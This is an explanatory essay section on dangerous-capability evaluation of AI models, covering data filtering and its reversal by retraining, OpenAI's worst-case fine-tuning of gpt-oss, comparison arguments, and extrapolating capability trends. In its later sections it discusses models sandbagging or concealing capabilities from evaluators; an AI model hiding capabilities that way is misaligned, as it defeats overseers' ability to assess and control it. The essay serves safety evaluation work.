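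Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that retraining a model for ten thousand steps, on about 300 million tokens, costs about $50 in computing time, provided that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model. They also tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins and hardly affected the rest, and the effect grew with the size of the model. But retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance, for no more than about $80 even with the largest model.

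The filtering also worked unevenly. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the largest filtered model was clearly worse at retroviruses, but Maiwald and colleagues could not be confident of a loss for any other family of viruses. For two families, the scores hardly changed. A developer who knew only that it had filtered out every viral protein might have assumed that the model would be equally bad at predictions for every family.

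Developers can also be wrong about what they removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents, so they filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. For their largest model, token filtering made learning about medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) warns that accurate labels are hard to get at the scale of a full training set. Estimates of how long a model stays ignorant also depend on how hard people have tried to teach it. *DETER* (2026) cites a finding that better retraining setups substantially reduced the durability that earlier studies had reported.

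### The worst an attacker could do

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to take retrained versions seriously, because other people will make them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which was meant to find out what a skilled attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars could achieve. Tests of the released version could not have shown this.

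The retrained model improved substantially in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity. Overall, it still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both fields. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach that level either.

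This supports a claim about attackers much better than sending more prompts to the original model, because it directly tests the nearby versions that matter. But OpenAI tried only some of the possible versions. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data were limited, that better tools might have helped, and that they did not restore the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. They suspect that extra biology data would not have brought an easy improvement, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a comparable model that had seen roughly twice as much of some biology data. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of restoring documents that OpenAI removed altogether, and Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest that restoring such material can make a large difference.

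### No more capable than a model already in use

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most of its tests, another open model already scored about as well. This suggests that the release would make little difference, but not that gpt-oss lacked a dangerous capability, since the other models might have had it too. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if none of them is a clear jump. If each of 15 releases were 5% better than the best model before it, the last would be about twice as good as the model they started from.

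Comparing a model with a more capable one can support the claim that it lacks a capability if the more capable model lacks it, as Anthropic argued for Haiku 5.5. This argument depends on the evidence about the more capable model. If that evidence is wrong, every model cleared by comparison may have been wrongly cleared too. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 also left an uncertain margin. When OpenAI published the study, it was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

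The other model must also be better at the relevant task, and an average score can't establish this. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, beat its predecessor at cybersecurity but often did no better at stealth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise reports that progress sped up on most of its measures around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on one that gave models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

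If the better model has been in public use for months, many more people have tried to misuse it than any developer could hire to test it. This strengthens the comparison only if someone would have noticed a successful attempt. A working attack on a large company's network would probably come to light, but a good answer to a private question about pathogens might not.

### Staying below the line until the next test

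Developers often want a null result to cover models they haven't built yet. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro to the next four months. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that its evaluation of GPT-5 assessed the risk from that model or "near-future models", and that extending the approach will take considerable work as models improve.

How far below the threshold a model must be depends on the speed of progress. METR measures progress partly by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model can complete about half the time. METR had estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* now gives an estimate of about three and a half months for recent models.

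| Doubling time | Growth in 4 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 3.5 months | 2.2 times | 11 times |
| 1.75 months | 4.9 times | 116 times |

Suppose a capability becomes dangerous when a model can finish tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the tested model can manage 20. The developer has seven months before models reach 40 hours at the older rate of progress, but three and a half at the newer rate, so a four-month assurance would expire half a month too late.

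The table's last row shows what would happen if progress became twice as fast again, which may be plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

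Data from OpenAI show an even sharper break. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (here, OpenAI's own code) before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss on a logarithmic scale had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the later rate, OpenAI makes what used to be a year's progress in about seven weeks. A developer who extrapolated the earlier trend in January 2026 would soon have badly underestimated progress.

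The faster rate may not last. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a worry in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it. If gw is right, there is less reason to expect the same pace in 2027. But this would hardly reassure someone relying on a trend, because applying a backlog of research all at once can push a model past a threshold just as a lasting acceleration can.

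A flat trend in loss can also be misleading. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model lacks a capability just because an older model built on an equally good base lacked it.

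Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in which OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broader capability indexes did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

Evaluators must also choose which developer's trend to extend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Someone at Anthropic who extended the company's own trend in mid-2025 would have missed the coming acceleration, even though OpenAI's models had already gone through one.

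Balesni and colleagues suggest testing models at regular intervals of general capability, so that evaluators can spot a sudden jump, or a stall that might mean sandbagging. This requires the models to differ only in size and in the computing power used to train or run them. If gw is right, OpenAI's recent models don't meet that requirement, because the company also changed its methods.

Following a trend also requires tests that new models can still fail. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a statement in Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". The co-founder of one security company said its agents had beaten every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. Once models reach the top of a test, their scores stop rising even if their abilities keep improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are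 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A developer with only saturated tests cannot tell how close its model is to a threshold above the level those tests can measure.

### When this evidence is worth more than further prompts

Suppose the evaluator in the running example learns that the company filtered the relevant material out of the training data. Suppose also that experiments with filtered and unfiltered models convince her that filtering prevents the capability in nine out of ten models that would otherwise have acquired it. Her starting probability falls from 1% to 0.1%. She would need about 2,300 clean prompts to get the same reduction from testing.

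The filtering helps even more if she is worried about concealment. With a 1 in 5 chance of concealment, no number of clean prompts could bring her odds below 1 to 495. With the lower starting probability that filtering gives her, the limit is 1 to 4,995. A model can't hide knowledge it never acquired, so the evidence from filtering doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

These figures apply to the model as the company trained it. If the company publishes the weights, others can retrain the model. The company could also connect it to a search tool that can find the missing material. In either case, the evaluator has to start again with the changed version, because sending the original model another 5,000 prompts would not show what the changed version can do.

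Testing the current model on more prompts also can't make up for an unreliable trend. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of a sudden acceleration before the next scheduled test, and an even chance that it would give the next model the capability. She must then give the next model at least a 5% chance of having the capability, whatever the current model's results. To lower that figure, she would have to test the new model before anyone uses it.
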